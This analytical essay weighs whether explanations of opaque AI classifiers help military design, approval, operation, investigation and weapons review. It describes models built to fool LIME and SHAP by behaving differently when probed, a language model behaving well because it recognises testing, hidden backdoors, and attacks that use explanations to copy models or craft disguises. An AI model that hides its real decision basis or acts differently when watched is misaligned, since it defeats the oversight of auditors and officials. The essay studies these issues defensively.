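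Wood's historical example is Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. He attributes the mistake to overconfidence in the ship's Aegis combat system, a poor interface and bad cooperation between units. The case is good evidence that a crew can misuse a system that its engineers understand, but weaker evidence about neural networks, which even their engineers don't fully understand.

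### Training people as handlers

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) compares an opaque AI system to a combat dog. A handler can't read the dog's mind but learns when it is likely to misbehave. Wood wants an AI system's future handlers to take part in its training, learn what data it was trained on, and try to trick or break it. In the field, they would decide when to use it and answer for the results. Afterwards, they would help technicians work out what went wrong.

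Handlers' attempts to break the system are the most useful part of this proposal for security. A handler who has used netting to hide trucks from the classifier will be slower to trust it when it reports none on a wooded road.

Wood acknowledges that the analogy has limits. Electronic warfare and poisoned training data don't affect dogs, and one fault in networked AI can spread to many machines. He also warns that handlers may become too attached to their machines. In one story he cites, a bomb-disposal soldier ran 164 feet (50 metres) under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

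Lack of feedback is a more serious problem for the surveillance aircraft. A dog's handler usually finds out when the dog bites the wrong person, but the aircraft's handler may never learn that the classifier missed a truck. After a year of patrols, the handler could therefore be more confident without being a better judge of the classifier. Retraining can also change the classifier's behaviour overnight, and familiarity with it would not reveal a backdoor that nobody has triggered. Holding the handler responsible for such a backdoor would be hard to defend.

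Wood notes in passing that pet owners aren't always good at predicting what their animals will do, even when they trust them. He also accepts that explanations could either help experienced handlers or give them a false sense of security, and that only studies of real teams can show which.

### Tested drugs and opponents who adapt

Doctors prescribe some drugs, such as lithium for bipolar disorder, without fully knowing how they work. Trials show that lithium helps and at what dose it becomes dangerous, and doctors can treat patients on that basis. An official could likewise approve an opaque classifier based on its trials. Wood's 2026 paper makes the related point that a military system would earn trust in its capability and reliability if it worked as intended in every one of a huge range of tests, even if it were opaque.

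The comparison works well for fog, which doesn't change in response to trial results, but badly for an opponent, who can look for a netting pattern that the trials missed and use it every time.

Antibiotics are a closer comparison. Bacteria evolve resistance, so a drug that passed its trials can stop working, and doctors have to keep checking. But bacteria change through chance mutations, and doctors can notice resistance when patients don't recover. An opponent can deliberately search for a disguise that works, keep it secret and save it for an important attack.

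A classifier's track record alone is not enough against an adaptive opponent. To make up for this, explanations would have to predict how the classifier responds to disguises nobody has tried, which present methods rarely do. Explanations can still suggest where a red team should start.

### What DARPA's explainable-AI programme set out to do

DARPA planned its Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to a retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021). The goal was AI that users could understand and "appropriately" trust. Gunning and Aha wrote in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that this required more explainable models, effective ways of presenting explanations, and a better understanding of the psychology involved.

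Gunning's 2017 slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, list questions that users have about an AI system, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" The last two are much harder because answering them requires predictions. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) cites Adamson's criticism that the programme assumed researchers could show how AI decisions might be explained.

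*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes the main user study by one of the programme's teams. Participants played a custom game built in the strategy video game StarCraft II, with helper agents that had learned by trial and error. The researchers recorded how well participants played and what they believed about the agent when playing alone, with an agent but no explanation, and with the agent after an explanation. The agents were good at some things and bad at others, so players benefited from learning when to rely on them.

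The team concluded that players began with "impressively wrong" ideas about the agents, and that those with more accurate ideas worked better with the agents. The paper reports no effect sizes because it leaves the full results to another publication. If players always saw the explanations last, some of any improvement could also have come from practice.

However, Mohan reports from evaluations of DARPA's projects that the mental effort of interpreting explanations can make users perform worse. The two findings are compatible, because an explanation may correct a false belief during training and still distract someone who has to act quickly.

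### Do explanations improve decisions or only raise trust?

An explanation can raise trust without improving decisions. Suppose an analyst sees the classifier's answer for each object and decides whether the object is a vehicle. The classifier is right with probability $p$. The analyst accepts right answers with probability $a$ and wrong answers with probability $b$. The share of correct decisions is then

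$$p\,a+(1-p)(1-b)$$

The table compares three invented cases. The last column shows what happens if an opponent's disguises reduce the classifier's accuracy to 50%.

| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions, classifier 90% accurate | Correct decisions, classifier 50% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 50% | 86% | 70% |
| Makes every answer more convincing | 95% | 95% | 86% | 50% |
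| Helps the analyst notice errors | 90% | 10% | 90% | 90% |

In an ordinary trial with a 90% accurate classifier, the first two cases would differ only in that analysts with the convincing explanations trusted the classifier more. The harm would appear only when an opponent started causing errors. A useful study therefore has to measure what people do when the AI is wrong, and should include many trials in which it is wrong.

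The best evidence for explanations comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), a set of experiments at ETH Zurich with domain experts. Some experts saw only the AI's predictions, while others also saw heat maps explaining them. In a manufacturing task, the median error rate with heat maps was a fifth of the rate without them. Only the explanations differed between the groups, so the comparison isolates their effect. The participants were professionals, which makes the result more relevant to military analysts. But manufacturers don't usually face someone who designs products to fool the AI, so the result doesn't show how the experts would have coped with deception.

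Other studies suggest that the benefit depends on the method of explanation. Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues (2024), in *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, gave people a task in which doing well would indicate that an explanation had helped. The methods differed in how much trust or scepticism they produced, and in how well people could judge whether the AI was right. A buyer therefore can't assume that a heat map on the analyst's screen will help just because another kind of explanation did.

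*Explain To Decide* (2023), a review, cites a meta-analysis of 44 studies from nine papers in which people performed better on average with explainable AI. This average is hard to interpret without knowing what explainable AI was compared with. People who receive an AI's answer and an explanation may do better than people working alone simply because the answer is usually right. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) reviewed 97 papers that tested explanations on people and found such evaluations still "rather sparse".

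### Explanations built to mislead

Errors in an explanation can also be deliberate. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues used the fact that both methods run a model on many altered copies of an input. The copies often look unlike real data, so a dishonest designer can train a detector to recognise them and build a model with two behaviours:

$$m(x)=\begin{cases}f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks real}\\ g(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks altered}\end{cases}$$

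The model uses $f$ for real decisions, but the explanation mostly describes $g$. For example, a model could base decisions about criminal defendants on race while its explanations pointed to an irrelevant feature.

The surveillance aircraft's contractor could use the same trick to hide a classifier's reliance on dust. The classifier would respond to dust in ordinary photographs but to wheels in the patched copies that LIME produces. Government testers could expose this by photographing real trucks on a paved road, but an official who relied on the explanations would miss it.

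A language model can also write a persuasive argument for a wrong answer. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, gave 205 people 40 questions each on subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics. Every question came with an answer and a short explanation written by a language model. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated how much they trusted each answer on a scale from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

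Participants based about 65% of their trust ratings mainly on the explanation. In those ratings, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants who relied on their own knowledge were better at telling the two apart, giving 4.47 to wrong answers and 5.76 to right ones. On hard questions, people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. The most persuasive explanations used citations or statistics and a neutral tone, as an expert might.

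Participants were fooled less completely than the headline result suggests. Across all ratings, they trusted wrong answers about 0.4 points less than right ones. Trust in right and wrong answers was nearly equal only among people who said they had relied on the explanation, and someone who noticed an error may have given another reason. The study also had no group that saw answers without explanations, so it doesn't show how much trust the explanations added. Participants came from a US university and an online work platform, and they only rated their trust instead of making decisions with consequences.

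Still, the study describes a realistic attack. An intruder who can rewrite text between a model and its user can mislead the user without changing the model. If the ground station's language model wrongly reported a valley as empty, the intruder could add a reassuring paragraph about sensor coverage and past patrols. Fan and colleagues suggest checking every number and citation in an explanation against an independent source and marking those that can't be verified, though they haven't tested this defence.

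### What explanations reveal to an attacker

An accurate explanation can help an opponent even if nobody has tampered with it. An attacker who could read the exact scores of the linear model with 10,000 pixels needed 10,001 queries to work out its weights. With an exact saliency map, one query is enough, because

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}=w_i$$

and the map therefore contains every weight. The attacker could then calculate the pixel changes that hide a truck.

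*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In thirteen, attackers copied models; in nine, they tried to determine whether a particular record was in the training data; and in four, they reconstructed private inputs or parts of them. One study is counted in both of the first two groups. In one experiment on handwritten digits, a copy reached 95% accuracy after ten queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only labels. For larger networks, gradients reduced the number of queries roughly tenfold.

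Attacks meant to reveal which records a model was trained on gave less consistent results. One attack on financial records correctly identified about 5% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of the others, but similar attacks did little better than guessing in several tests on two other datasets. Saliency maps can also help attackers reconstruct a picture, because they preserve some of its layout. If the aircraft encrypted its pictures but sent the maps unprotected, someone who intercepted a map might learn roughly what the camera had seen.

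Nearly all of this evidence comes from civilian data, and Oksuz and colleagues caution against ranking the attacks because the studies assumed different kinds of access. They found no type of explanation that was always unsafe. Turning explanations off doesn't completely solve the problem, since an attacker can sometimes build them from the model's answers. But if only engineers use the detailed maps, the aircraft doesn't need to transmit them. Keeping them in the laboratory would preserve most of their value and expose less to interception.

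### Design and approval

The evidence for explanation is clearest in design, where Wood also thinks it helps most. Suppose a map suggests that the aircraft's classifier responds to dust. The engineers can test this on trucks without dust and collect better training pictures if the map was right. A wrong explanation wastes some of their time but doesn't endanger a patrol, because they test it before acting on it. But if the maps show nothing suspicious, they have learned little about disguises or triggers that weren't in the pictures.

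Explanations can improve the test plan used for approval, but they can't replace the trials. If an explanation shows that dust matters, the official can add it to the operating conditions and require tests with and without it. An explanation can also justify withholding approval, for example if it shows that a language model behaves well partly because it recognises that it is being tested. A reassuring explanation deserves less weight, especially when it comes from a contractor who wants the system approved. Government testers should at least produce their own explanations and check them against real pictures.

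### Operation

The evidence on showing explanations to operators is mixed. The ETH experiments show that a heat map can help experts overrule a wrong answer. But the evaluations of DARPA's projects suggest that the effort of interpreting explanations can make people perform worse, and Fan and colleagues found that people who rely on them may not notice errors. Before adding a display to the ground station, the programme office could run a trial in which only some analysts have it. The classifier should be wrong often enough to show whether the display helps analysts catch its mistakes. Some of those mistakes should be caused by a red team's disguises, since ordinary errors may look different.

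Analysts could also learn the classifier's known weaknesses in training, such as that it often misses trucks under trees. They could recall this quickly during a patrol, without having to interpret a map.

### Investigating a failure

Investigators have more time than operators and usually need to explain only one event. Suppose commanders fired on a bus that a classifier had marked as a military vehicle. If the unit had kept the picture, the model file and the settings, investigators could rerun the calculation. They could remove the bus's roof rack from the picture and see whether the classifier's score for "military vehicle" dropped. By testing other changes in the same way, they could find out what raised the score, even if nobody could explain the classifier in general.

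Investigators would also need to know what the analyst saw. An explanation on the screen may have contributed to the mistake, so the unit should record it along with the classifier's answer. To detect tampering, investigators would need the picture both as it left the camera and as it reached the classifier. They should also examine the interface and the communication between units. In the case of Iran Air 655, a full account of the software would have left out much of what went wrong.

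### Legal review of weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews of weapons. A reviewer assessing an armed version of the aircraft would need to know how well it distinguishes military vehicles from civilian ones in the conditions where commanders plan to use it, and trials show this more directly than explanations do.

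A reviewer also needs to know what the system does not take into account. In his 2026 paper, Wood describes a weapon that reliably finds and hits enemy vehicles but does not check whether civilians are nearby. The reviewer could discover this from the design documents, without an explanation of the neural network. Explanations would be more useful for finding unexpected cues that the network relies on. If engineers learned that it treated canvas covers as a sign of a military truck, the reviewer could ask for tests with farm trucks that have canvas covers.

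Later changes can make the review out of date. Wood cites McFarland and Assaad, who argue that weapons that continue to learn during use need much stricter review but are not automatically illegal. Outsiders may have little chance to check any of this. Mohan reports that several countries don't want to be required to carry out standardised reviews of lethal autonomous weapons, and prefer voluntary or internal reviews that follow their own criteria.
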